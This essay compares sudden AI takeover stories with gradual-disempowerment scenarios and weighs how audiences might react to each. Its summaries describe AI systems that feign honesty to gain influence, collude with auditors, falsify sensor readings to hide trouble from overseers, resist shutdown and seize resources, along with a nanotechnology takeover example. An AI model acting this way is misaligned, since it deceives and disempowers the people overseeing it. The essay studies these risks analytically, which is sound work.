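# Gradual AI failure stories: do they escape ridicule, and do they fail to alarm?

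## The two kinds of story and the claim about them

People who warn about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often explain the danger with a story of how it might arrive, and most of these stories are of two kinds. In a sudden takeover story, an AI system quickly seizes control from humans by its own plan. In a gradual failure story, humans lose control step by step, through bad measures of success, competitive markets and institutions that hand their decisions to machines. A hostile AI may or may not take part. Either kind can end in an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An existential risk is the risk of such an outcome. One view holds that gradual stories are harder to mock than takeover stories, but also harder to picture, less urgent, and easy to confuse with ordinary trouble over technology.

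The best-known takeover story is about paperclips. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised it, and Kasirzadeh (2024) retells it in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. Engineers give a machine far cleverer than any human the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The machine works out that humans might switch it off and that their bodies contain usable material, so it gets rid of them, though it bears them no malice. Staying switched on and gathering resources help with almost any goal, so a harmless-sounding goal doesn't make the machine safe. In other versions, the system deceives people by behaving well until it is strong enough to win, and some versions give it robots or nanotechnology. Kasirzadeh calls this kind of risk "decisive" because an abrupt, large-scale event settles humanity's fate.

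CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* tells a gradual story about an imaginary firm called Hammer Co. Its head has known the workers and their families for years and does not want to sack anyone. Then a competitor buys robots and AI agents that make hammers faster and more cheaply. Most customers want the cheapest hammer, so Hammer Co. must follow or close, and every other firm faces the same choice. Human skills fade until nobody can check the machines' decisions. Governments that no longer need people as taxpayers or soldiers have less reason to listen to them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gave this thesis its name and argues that replacing human participation with AI erodes human influence over the economy, culture and the state, perhaps permanently.

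Gradual stories can end dramatically. In the version Kasirzadeh calls "accumulative", many smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. This story still counts as gradual because the two kinds differ in how humans lose control.

Researchers have given the takeover kind most of their attention. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review commissioned by governments, separates "active" loss of control, in which AI systems work to undermine human control, from "passive" loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast to oversee properly. Active scenarios that nobody intended had drawn the largest share of research. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) still finds that talk of losing control typically means takeover by a capable and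 misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what people want from it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes both kinds but examines only the active one. The slow kind is now on the research agenda too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* counts gradual, systemic change among the routes by which humans could lose control. The public may be less aware of it. Jay Chooi, who runs a company that tracks AI-driven robotics, told CBS News that this route, unlike rogue AI, is "not in the mainstream consciousness".

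### Why campaigners tell stories

People who warn that AI could take control from humanity have no past case to point to, unlike people who warn about floods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that the relevant abilities had appeared in laboratories in rudimentary form, and it describes the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk as uncertain. Kasirzadeh notes that numerical estimates rely on data, which are scarce for unprecedented risks, so researchers turn to methods such as building scenarios. A story at least sets out a chain of causes that a critic can inspect step by step.

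Stories can also make consequences that listeners have never experienced more concrete. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts from a finding in psychology that such consequences tend to feel distant in time, space, social connection or likelihood, and that distant events stay abstract. The blog Cold Takes chooses its AI story partly for this reason. It describes the situation closest to today and easiest to visualise, and only then discusses how the picture might be wrong if other possibilities play out.

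The drawback is that people may read the story literally, taking an illustration for a prediction of exactly those events. A critic who shows that one detail is unlikely may then seem to have disproved the whole danger. People who believe in the danger can make the same mistake. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) was an early gradual story, published on the web forum LessWrong. A commenter, Wei Dai, worried that a vivid account of one AI risk would lead readers to see it as the main or only thing to fear.

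That post was an early contrast between the two kinds of story. It opens with the "stereotyped image of AI catastrophe", in which a powerful, malicious system surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, thought failure would probably not look like that and tried to describe something more realistic. The post contains no advice on public relations. In the comments, he said he thought people relying on common sense would react to a "robots kill everyone" scenario with incredulity, and that picturing it leads people to underestimate how hard the technical problem is. But he objected to the picture because it misleads people, not because they laugh at it.

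Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, makes a similar choice seven years later, again on grounds of likelihood. Skorburg argues that today's AI agents are too unreliable to carry out an acute takeover, and that most ways of making them reliable involve rebuilding human work around them. Skorburg worries more about this rebuilding than about a rebellion. We cannot judge whether that is right from evidence about persuasion, because a gradual story could easily be more probable but less persuasive.

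### Four claims and their tests

Testing the view that gradual stories escape ridicule but fail to alarm requires defining four terms. Ridicule means dismissing a claim by making it laughable, without answering its argument. Skorburg's point about unreliable agents is therefore criticism, whereas "you have watched too many films" is ridicule. Vividness is how concrete, close and emotionally engaging a message is to its audience. Urgency is an audience's sense that action is needed now, and salience is how high people rank an issue among the problems that matter to them. For a voter who thinks governments should act on AI this year but cares more about rent and hospitals, AI is urgent but low in salience.

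With those terms in place, the view breaks into four claims, and each could be true without the others.

The ridicule claim is that gradual stories draw less mockery. To test it, sceptical readers could be given one story or the other, matched for length and quality. The claim would gain support if they joked less about the gradual story and compared it less often to science fiction, and it would be in doubt if they mocked both equally. Counting jokes in newspapers is a poorer test because, if Chooi is right, far fewer commentators have heard the gradual story, so fewer are in a position to mock it. A fair count would measure mockery relative to the attention each story receives.

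Gradual stories can be expected to be less vivid because they may have no striking event to describe. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the think tank RAND, explains in Homeland Security Newswire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* that people might lose their agency to AI with no "clear, dramatic moment", and that the loss could even feel like a relief. In one route he describes, the AI casts no vote and only shapes which options people see, which would be very hard to film. The vividness claim would be supported if readers rated gradual stories as less concrete and less close than takeover stories, or remembered them less well a week later. A gradual story that matched a takeover story on those measures would count against it. Hammer Co., with its reluctant boss and sacked neighbours, suggests that a writer can get at least some way towards such a match. One dull text therefore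 proves little about gradual stories in general, since the problem may be how it was written.

Urgency can be measured by what people want done and how soon. The claim that gradual stories convey less urgency would gain support if their listeners were content to leave regulation for later, or were less willing to sign a petition or call a politician than listeners to a takeover story. An equal or stronger demand for action now would count against it, and some gradual stories do imply a need for haste. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described a world that has delegated its work to something like 100 billion AI employees, after which humans can no longer reverse the change. On Christiano's account, the useful time to act is before the delegation is complete, when life may still look fairly normal. Listeners may not feel hurried by that, even though the argument implies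 urgency.

The remaining claim is that audiences mistake gradual stories for accounts of ordinary technology harm, meaning familiar, bounded harm such as job loss, scams, biased decisions or screen addiction. The mistake would be understandable, because the early parts of a gradual story really are about ordinary harms, and the listener has to notice where they stop being bounded. Kasirzadeh points out that the smaller risks that add up to an accumulative catastrophe are usually called ethical or social risks. Chin and colleagues, who define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, conclude that AI far below superhuman level can already reduce people's control.

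A good way to test this claim is to ask listeners to retell the story. Retellings that mention only lost jobs and retraining schemes would support it, while any that include the irreversible loss would weaken it. Carl Shulman, another commenter under Christiano's post, complained of a related misreading, in which the wording led readers to think no robot armies would seize control in these scenarios. But researchers should not count every mild reaction as a misunderstanding, because someone can understand the full thesis and still disagree, expecting nothing worse than a spell of unemployment.

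### Why the claims can come apart

The four can vary separately, so they don't form a single scale from dull and respectable to gripping and silly. People stop drinking tap water as soon as they read a notice that it is unsafe, even though the notice has no imagery. A film about a robot army can be extremely vivid and still make its audience laugh.

There is also experimental evidence on other subjects, from two randomised experiments that Ashkinaze and colleagues ran with about 1,900 adults in total. Some participants wrote a story about their own life with help from an AI system. In the first experiment the story concerned a 14-month wait for a medical specialist after cuts to science funding, and in the second a cyberattack on satellites. Comparison groups read an expert-written story on the same general subject or used the system to write about something unrelated. Compared with the expert-written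 story, the personal one made the risk feel closer by nearly the same amount in both experiments: 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers spread. But support for policies to address the risk rose by only 0.16 standard deviations for science funding, compared with 0.54 for satellites. Part of that gap may be due to measurement, since the first experiment measured attitudes with two questions and the second with seven. Closeness is also only one part of vividness, and policy support is an imperfect stand-in for urgency.

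Behaviour is even harder to change. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) reports a randomised test in which American parents read letters about climate change that an AI had written as if from the future. The letters stirred emotion, but the study found no consistent evidence that they changed behaviour.

The claims can also be related, which makes a single result easy to misread. Details such as nanotechnology or a wall of paperclips make a takeover story memorable, but they also make it easy to mock. A listener who mistakes the gradual story for a complaint about job losses has nothing to laugh at. So if gradual stories do draw less ridicule, it may be because people have not noticed what the stories assert.

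Several kinds of evidence bear on all this, and each has its own weakness:

- Arguments about how audiences ought to react can be perfectly sound and still describe no actual audience.
- Press reception, meaning reviews, columns and news reports, records the views of professional commentators, who respond to a particular book or author as much as to the kind of story it tells.
- Surveys and message tests, in which people rate, rank or react to alternative wordings or themes, depend heavily on the wording and may pick up worries that never cross people's minds unprompted.
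- Experiments can isolate the effect of a text through random assignment, but usually one text has to stand for its whole kind, and researchers often take their measurements minutes after the reading.
- Focus groups let people explain themselves at length, but they are too small to yield percentages, and one confident talker can carry the room.
- Canvassing, in which campaigners talk to strangers at the door or in the street, reaches only those who agree to stop, and the record of what they said often comes from the person trying to persuade them.

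## How the gradual failure stories work

Gradual failure stories differ more than their shared label suggests. They vary in what pressures people to hand over decisions and in how many people are left alive at the end.

### Pursuing what can be counted

In the first part of *What failure looks like*, Christiano expects machine learning to widen the existing gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages, count which ones work and use those again. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote has no such count to rely on, and has to understand what Bob cares about and what Alice would do in office. Machine learning, in which software improves by trial and error against a score, suits the first task much better because it can search through far more strategies than any human team.

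When a goal is hard to measure, people choose a proxy, something measurable that they pursue instead. For example, they use reported life satisfaction as a proxy for a good life, and reported crime as a proxy for crime. An invented example with round numbers shows how using reported crime can go wrong.

Suppose a city has 2,000 crimes a year and its residents report 1,000 of them. The city buys an AI system to run its crime-reporting service and pays the supplier to reduce reports by 10% a year. Nobody asks for a cover-up. The system tests hundreds of small changes to the online form, the phone menu and the replies victims receive, and keeps those that lower the count. A longer form puts off people who have had a bicycle stolen, and a soothing reply persuades others that there is no point in continuing. Reports fall, but the number of crimes stays the same.

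| Year | Crimes | Reports | Share of crimes reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 900 | 45% |
| 2 | 2,000 | 810 | about 41% |
| 3 | 2,000 | 729 | about 36% |
| 4 | 2,000 | about 656 | about 33% |
| 5 | 2,000 | about 590 | about 30% |

After five years, reports have fallen by 41%, and unreported crimes have risen from 1,000 to about 1,410. If residents still reported half of all crimes, 590 reports would mean about 1,180 crimes. So officials who look only at reports cannot tell a much safer city from one where victims report fewer crimes. They could find out by asking a random sample of residents whether they had been robbed or attacked. But if the city then writes the survey result into the supplier's contract, the system has an incentive to influence the survey answers too.

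Christiano's own version includes worse harms than long forms. Police forces end up hiding their failures and manipulating or coercing citizens to keep complaints down. Companies that once profited by serving customers come to profit by deceiving them, capturing regulators and stealing. Investors grow rich on paper and try to use the money to change the world, but their advisers only manipulate them into believing they have changed it. Lawmakers find it easier to shape what voters notice than to solve voters' problems.

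For a while people see these failures and repair them with better proxies and rules against abuse. Eventually the repairs become too complicated for people to reason about, so they hand that job to AI systems as well, which also pursue something easy to measure, though perhaps over a longer period. Anyone who later attempts a large reform has to push against millions of systems that are each pursuing a simple target.

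Christiano gives several reasons why nobody halts the process. People do get richer for a time. Many of them sense that something is wrong, but their reform movements are badly aimed. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. The appearance of prosperity is easy to measure, so the systems work to maintain it. Well-informed people can honestly disagree about whether the AI systems' aims are any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. There may be no single point at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Nobody has to die in this part of the post, which Christiano calls going out "with a whimper".

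### Better measures, same failure

An obvious answer to the crime example is to measure better, and people do this in Christiano's second story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). Alignment is the task of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and "outer" alignment concerns the goal that developers train a system to pursue. The story has a more competent society, a somewhat harder technical problem and a worse outcome than Christiano expects, and he does not offer it as a forecast.

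The story begins with an economic boom in which AI systems run factories and shipping, design factory robots and decide which companies deserve investment. Defence contractors use them to design drones. At first all of this makes sense to the people involved, who are making a great deal of money. Then the work becomes too complex for them to follow. Engineers can no longer explain why one robot design beats another, investors cannot assess an argument about where the economy will be in six months, and generals have no idea how a war between billions of drones would go. So people judge by results: the shares pay out, customers like the products, and the cities survive in war games.

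Some of the results turn out to be fake. An AI financial adviser puts its client's savings into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report nonexistent revenue. In one war game the defending drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt its communications, so that everything looks fine from outside. People fix each of these problems sensibly. They penalise an adviser if anyone discovers a fraud, even years later, and they audit the auditors. They install a hundred more cameras where one could be hacked. When criminals' drones begin to threaten cities, new regulations that nobody really understands make the attacks traceable. The attacks stop, and people can see that they are safe.

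By now people have built a vast apparatus for making sure that no trouble is ever reported. While humans understood the world outside, that was nearly the same as making sure there was no trouble, but it no longer is once machines have built the sensors, the communications network and the systems that check both. A human inspector who visits a factory finds machinery that nobody can identify, and has to ask another AI system whether it makes household goods or weapons. Auditors trained to be sceptical always find a problem, but they can never demonstrate it in terms a human could follow, and people grow numb to their warnings.

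For a time, countries can still stop, but one that stopped alone would give up any hope of defending itself. Life is also pleasant, with beautiful new homes and better health. Then machines destroy or hack the sensors and seize the data centres, where they replace the incoming data with false readings that are always good. They stop or kill the people who try to intervene. Humans end up "either dead or totally disempowered", while the readings that the machines were trained to optimize are all perfect.

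The mistake here is much harder to ridicule as stupidity than the one in the crime example, because people respond to every failure they detect. Christiano argues that they can improve their measures only by recognising new problems, which they do at human speed while the automated world accelerates. He guesses the whole process might take three to 30 years, depending partly on where one starts counting, and sets the story near the fast end. He thinks a much slower version would be significantly less frightening, mostly because people would have longer to solve the problem. He also mentions a messier alternative, in which fraud and theft by AI systems overwhelm society long before anyone builds such careful defences.

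### Systems that gather influence

Unlike the machines described so far, some in the second part of Christiano's 2019 post want power for its own sake, or at least behave as if they did. Developers train an AI system by keeping the behaviour that scores well. A hospital might try out two such systems as purchasing agents. One has learned to care about getting good supplies at a fair price. The other has a different aim that a bigger budget and more authority would serve, and it buys good supplies because that gets it more of both. The two have identical records, so the hospital has no reason to prefer the first.

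Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. They could be common, because influence is useful for many different aims, while the aim developers intend is a narrow target. But developers change systems in small steps, so a system may already be doing roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to improve its score by seeking influence. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking systems would appear if nobody made a special effort to prevent them. He thinks it possible, though less likely, that they would appear almost every time even if people tried hard.

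AI systems that seek influence would be difficult to remove. If a hospital gives more responsibility to whichever system seems honest, seeming honest becomes the best way to gain responsibility. Inspectors can catch a system that is only pretending to be honest only while they know something it doesn't. Once AI systems outthink human inspectors, the inspectors have to be AI systems too, and their training may also have made them seek influence.

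For years the influence-seekers are mostly useful. They earn money for their owners and give policy advice good enough that people keep asking for it. Occasionally one misbehaves openly. An automated company might disappear with the money, or an automated police system might start seizing resources when officials try to shut it down. People learn from such incidents, but responding to a systemic danger is expensive, and they may put it off until they get a clear warning. If they handle all the small failures well, there may never be a medium-sized one to provide that warning.

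Meanwhile society comes to depend on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. From then on the influence-seekers have less reason to cooperate, because they can gain more influence by securing a strong position in whatever follows a collapse than by behaving well. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack then sets off the collapse. A few systems go wrong and make the original shock worse, which puts other systems into conditions they weren't trained for, and those fail too. Frightened people make mistakes that add to the damage. The result might look like any other breakdown of a complex society, except that the survivors share the world with powerful systems that they probably cannot remove.

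In another possible, quieter ending, military leaders give an order one day and find that nobody carries it out. They try to restore their authority, but the institutions they would need are also automated. Christiano cautions that any precise picture of the catastrophe is unlikely to be right, and that he would expect something closer to the familiar takeover if AI progresses very fast. This part of his post already resembles that takeover in that AI systems end up working against people. It counts as gradual because humans hand over decisive influence bit by bit and the systems don't need a common plan.

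### Competition without a culprit

Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, wanted to show that humanity could die out without any one person, company or machine causing it. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells several versions of a story about what he calls the production web, a network of automated companies that supply one another and need nothing from anyone else.

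In the first version, technology companies sell software that advises managers, and managers discover that it can do almost their entire job. Firms that hold back from using it this way lose business to competitors. The most automated companies also make deals faster, so they increasingly trade with each other. Some supply raw materials or land, some handle construction and power, and some use robots to make nearly anything. One of them develops software that can do engineering work, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their human workers, who leave on very generous terms.

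The public has little to complain about, because goods are plentiful and cheap. This also makes the companies hard to challenge legally, since competition law that judges companies by whether consumers benefit offers no way to act against them. The companies have switched to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow for them, which leaves auditors without a useful paper trail. Even board members cannot tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time everyone is certain that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies then use up or destroy things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can live.

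Critch then changes the details but keeps the same ending in every version. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and prosper, so stricter countries relax their rules. Officials eventually find that they could shut the network down only by fighting a civil war against the companies and the people who rely on them.

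Critch compares this kind of failure to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. Different people lead at different moments, and anyone who wanders off soon catches up, so the group still arrives. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it recovers from interruptions, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't depend on who takes which step. In the production web, competition to produce keeps the process on course. If one company decided to keep its human managers, its customers would go elsewhere. Making a single company or AI system safe might therefore not prevent the catastrophe, so Critch recommends easing the competitive pressure as well as improving the individual systems.

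The process can also be fast. Critch retells the production web as a story that takes little more than two years. It starts with automated organisations that earn an invented currency by arranging business deals. By the end of the first year they are building 100,000 free houses a day, and almost everyone is delighted. Soon afterwards they cover the planet with factories that build more factories. Critch also describes a "flash war" in which two countries promise to annihilate each other if attacked, and a faulty detection system reports an attack that never happened. Everyone dies, whether the retaliation is automatic or human officers act on the false report. This story is as fast as a takeover but has no AI system with a plan, so it doesn't fit neatly under either label.

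### Institutions that stop needing people

In Critch's story, companies drop humans once they no longer need them. Kulveit and colleagues apply a similar idea to society as a whole, arguing that institutions serve people for two reasons. The first is that people deliberately steer them by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The second is that institutions need human work and thought to run, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that could run without people.

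The economy is the clearest example. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US output, and for over a century about 60% of output has gone to pay for labour. People can buy coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas want to earn money, and they can afford it because someone pays them for their own work. If AI does the work instead, workers by default stop being paid, and businesses have less reason to make what workers want.

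Several pressures besides competition push firms to replace people with AI. Employing a person involves minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions, few of which apply to software. A company can copy a capable AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. If young people and employers expect machines to do a job soon, they stop investing in the skills for it, and the resulting shortage of skilled people becomes another reason to automate. The early signs could be misleading. In a simplified projection that Kulveit and colleagues include, wages grow at first, then collapse before machines have taken over every task.

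Culture has had a similar safeguard. Harmful ideas have always spread, but an ideology that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. This safeguard weakens if AI systems can create, spread and act on ideas without human believers. A milder possibility is that human culture flourishes but hardly matters. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, though the cultures remain marginal in the modern states around them.

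Rulers have needed citizens to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers, police and officials. They have also had to consider that the army might refuse to fire on a crowd. Governments funded by oil revenue already tend to be less responsive to their citizens. A government funded by taxes on AI companies could become similarly unresponsive, and if it also had automated police, it would no longer need to worry about officers refusing orders. Elections might continue while AI systems draft the laws and advise politicians on what those laws mean.

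According to the paper, a healthy institution's attempt to rescue a failing one can backfire. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income to make up for lost wages. Citizens can buy food again, but the economic problem has become a political one, because they now depend on the state for their living when it no longer depends on them for revenue. Meanwhile, companies can spend their growing wealth on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which makes the tax harder to impose.

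People as a whole could lose their influence even if every AI system does what its owner asks and none seizes power, which is why Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual systems is not enough. They describe two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable and may even become richer, but the economy and the state no longer respond to them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, though entertainment might still be cheap.

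*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a study by two RAND researchers, describes the loss of influence at the smaller scale of a single decision. Moon and Boudreaux advise organisations to track how far humans still make up "decisive coalitions", roughly the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a matter. In the interview that Homeland Security Newswire carried, Boudreaux set out three ways people can lose their say. A hypothetical school board of five people who decide by majority vote can illustrate all three.

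The first is disenfranchisement, in which people drop out of a decision altogether. For example, the board lets software approve all repairs and stops discussing them. The second is AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems in effect join the group that decides. If the board gives votes to four AI advisers, it has nine members and needs five votes to pass anything, so the five humans can still prevail if they all agree. With a fifth AI adviser, it has ten members and needs six votes, so the humans can no longer pass anything by themselves. The third is agenda control. The five humans keep their votes and no AI system has one, but software cuts 40 proposals to three. The board chooses freely among the three and never learns what was in the other 37.

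Only the second of these changes would show up in a list of who votes, so Boudreaux suggests tracking other signs over time, such as how often people overrule an AI recommendation, how long they have to think about it and how many kinds of decision a system handles. Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to check whether they could return decisions to humans, which would mean keeping people who still know how to make them. The Washington Stand, an opinion outlet that covered the study, reports a warning that skills fade when nobody uses them, so institutions gradually lose the ability to overrule their machines.

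Christiano gave a further reason why a reversal might fail in the AXRP interview that introduced the 100 billion AI employees. He said that people would lack alternatives, and that the collective system they had created would also be powerful enough to stop them. By then AI systems would be doing almost all the work in the world, and they would not want anyone to undo the change. The RAND account includes no such confrontation. It describes a gradual loss of control over decisions and leaves open whether the decisions turn out badly.

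### Many small harms and one large shock

Kasirzadeh tells a story with much more visible damage. It is set in 2040 and is called "perfect storm MISTER", after the harms it combines: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Most of these harms are familiar from today's news, but in the story each has become much worse.

In one gradual failure story, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices and link them into networks that can attack power stations. Small laboratories use AI to develop dangerous germs. Governments of every kind watch their citizens, who censor themselves in response. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, while the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy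 has split into a bloc led by the United States and another centred on China, each with its own technology and finance.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable, and people riot. A healthier society might recover, but years of propaganda have left people unwilling to cooperate or believe official instructions. AI errors that had seemed minor now disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy at home to organise a joint response, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and the collapse may be irreversible.

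The harms in this story matter because they interact, each leaving society less able to cope with the next. Neither unemployment nor fake videos would destroy civilisation alone, but a society with mass unemployment has less money and patience for an emergency, and one full of fake videos has trouble agreeing that there is an emergency. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with the paperclip story, in which a single superintelligent system causes all the disruption and reaches every part of society. In the gradual story, disruption comes from many sources that each affect only some parts of society, and the damage spreads where those parts connect.

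The "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010 illustrates how slow change can end abruptly. Leading US share indices plunged and recovered within half an hour, temporarily wiping out almost $1 trillion in market value. Investigators traced the fall to one very large sell order and the automated trading programs that reacted to it. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats the crash as a precedent for gradual loss of control, because fast trading programs had spread through the market over years before it fell in minutes. The comparison supports the claim that a system can become fragile without anyone intending it, but it gives less support to the claim that the damage would be permanent, since prices recovered.

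Chin's precedent for sudden loss of control is the 1973 military coup in Chile, in which a powerful group conspired in secret to take power and then overthrew the government. In Chin's account of the Flash Crash, the damage came from the way many trading programs reacted to one another, and no such plan was necessary.

### How the stories end

The table compares the stories on the points most likely to affect an audience. A "hostile agent" here means an AI system that works against humans to pursue its own aims.

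| Story | Is there a hostile agent? | What drives the change? | Is there a visible moment of loss? | How does it end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano 2019, first part | No | AI systems pursue proxies too well | Probably not | People lose any real influence over society |
| Christiano 2019, second part | Yes, many | Training favours systems that seek influence, and society depends on them | Yes: a chain of failures, or an order that nobody obeys | Sudden breakdown, or a bloodless loss of command |
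| Christiano's 2021 story | Not at first, but machines finally kill people who interfere | People judge by results they cannot check, and no country dares to stop | No, because the sensors keep showing good news | Humans are dead or powerless |
| Critch 2021, production web | No single one | Companies compete to produce more, faster | Everyone realises, but too late | Extinction, as land, water and oxygen run out |
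| Kasirzadeh | None needed | Many harms weaken society | Yes: blackouts on three continents | Collapse and war |
| Kulveit and colleagues | None needed | Institutions no longer need people | Probably not | Permanent powerlessness, possibly extinction |
| Moon and Boudreaux | None needed | People delegate one sensible decision after another | Probably not | Humans no longer really decide anything |

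Only the first part of Christiano's 2019 post and the RAND account have endings that require no violence or mass death. Kasirzadeh's story and the main version of Christiano's second part end in a sudden collapse, and in Critch's story the companies leave no survivors. Kulveit and colleagues allow that people could lose power and still live comfortably, but they consider extinction plausible because people who cannot command resources may be unable to keep themselves alive.

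In a 2024 passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch gives a 50% chance that humanity will die out as a result of gradually ceding control to AI after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as humans across the board. He assigns most of that probability to the years between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. These are one researcher's personal estimates, but on that timetable a child born today might not reach 25, and most people would not call that a gradual problem.

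Stories labelled "gradual" can therefore differ in how they end, and even in how fast they move, which complicates any comparison of how audiences respond. Critch's story is about jobs if a campaigner stops at the generous retirement packages, but it becomes a story about human extinction if the campaigner continues to the missing oxygen. A listener may find that longer version as alarming, or as laughable, as a robot uprising.

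## Why gradual stories should be harder to ridicule, and what can still be attacked

Even so, there is an argument that gradual stories should usually attract less ridicule than takeover stories. It has three premises:

1. People who mock a warning need a target, such as an exotic device, a machine villain, a film everyone knows or a chain of very specific steps.
2. Takeover stories usually provide one.
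3. Gradual stories usually don't.

The list of targets leaves out warnings that seem out of proportion, which people also laugh at. Gradual stories are especially exposed to this ridicule because they begin with small things. Calling a dentist's new scheduling software a step towards human extinction sounds absurd, even with no robot in the story.

Whether a gradual story lacks the other targets depends on how far into the future the teller takes it. In a podcast interview that Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper, described a late stage that a satirist could easily mock. In his account, people may live for a long time in luxury apartments while machines run a growing economy. Eventually land or energy becomes scarce, and the government starts to see a small group of people on their own acre as "criminally decadent",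 because the same resources could sustain millions of virtual beings that seem more deserving.

Takeover stories tend to contain devices and villains. But the device is often only an example, and critics who attack it may not refute the argument it illustrates.

### The nanotechnology example

Critics often attack a device from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. The second item begins with the general claim that a sufficiently powerful intelligence with a reasonable connection to the outside world would not find it hard to gain overwhelming power that doesn't depend on human infrastructure. Yudkowsky gives his usual example only after this claim.

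In the example, an AI system gets onto the internet and emails DNA sequences to firms that make proteins to order. It bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture forms a microscopic factory that builds "diamondoid bacteria", tiny machines that copy themselves using sunlight and common elements from the air. They might ride the jet stream around the world, get into people's blood and wait, and then everyone on Earth dies within the same second.

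Yudkowsky calls this his "lower-bound model", meaning that a very powerful intelligence could do at least this much and might well have a better plan. He picked nanotechnology because he thought earlier analysis had shown it was physically possible. Some early critics questioned whether even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold. Yudkowsky remarks drily that this objection has become less common since AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts protein shapes.

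Other objections to the chemistry have held up better. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, the computational physicist titotal (2023) found no scholarly use of the phrase and concluded that Yudkowsky had probably coined it about two years earlier. titotal warns that readers who look up such a scientific-sounding term and find nothing will assume the writer is making things up.

In the early 2000s, a small group of scientists did research a related idea. They wanted to build objects atom by atom from diamond-like materials, which are strong and stiff, and hoped to have commercial "nanofactories" by 2030. One of their designs was a tool that would pick up a pair of carbon atoms, place it on a diamond surface and let go. At that scale, the tool can hold the atoms only by bonding with them. titotal compares this to gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to a wall and then ripping your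 hand away. In simulations, the better version of the tool failed to leave the carbon on the surface four times out of five. A later paper claimed success every time in a more advanced simulation, which titotal finds hard to believe. The project's only experimental team gave up on diamond after ten months, and the collaboration ended without placing any carbon atoms on a diamond surface.

*Grey goo is unlikely*, another critical post, raises the related objection that controlling individual atoms takes a large, complicated arrangement of other atoms around them. Such an arrangement would be very much like an enzyme, a protein that cells use to drive chemical reactions. If so, the deadly machines would have to look much more like ordinary biology.

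titotal guesses that nanotechnology of this kind is at least 60 years away at the present rate of research, if it is possible at all. AI might speed up the research, but people would still have to order parts, prepare samples and maintain equipment, and a good simulation can take weeks on a supercomputer. titotal assumes that AI will not rapidly improve itself in the next decade or so, which sets aside much of what worries Yudkowsky. When a commenter complained about this, titotal answered that the post was an investigation of one method and had never been presented as a debunking of AI risk as a whole.

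Other commenters used the analogy of a ship to argue over how much losing the example matters. In it, Alice has said ten times that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. An expert shows that the boilers are fine, and Alice then says the ship will sink anyway because it will hit a sandbar. She could still be right, but her listeners should trust her prediction a little less. One commenter objected that the original warning was about sabotage, and that exploding the boilers was only one answer to people who kept asking how anyone could sabotage a ship. Another pointed out that if ten of the clearest methods all turned out not to work, people would surely worry less about the saboteur, so ruling out one should make them worry slightly less.

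That last point seems right. The argument can do without the device, and *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, which later restated it in ten points, starts simply from the claim that general intelligence is very powerful. A commenter under titotal's post thought that highly engineered bacteria could do the killing instead. But Yudkowsky offered nanotechnology as an especially well-supported case, so readers can fairly object if it isn't.

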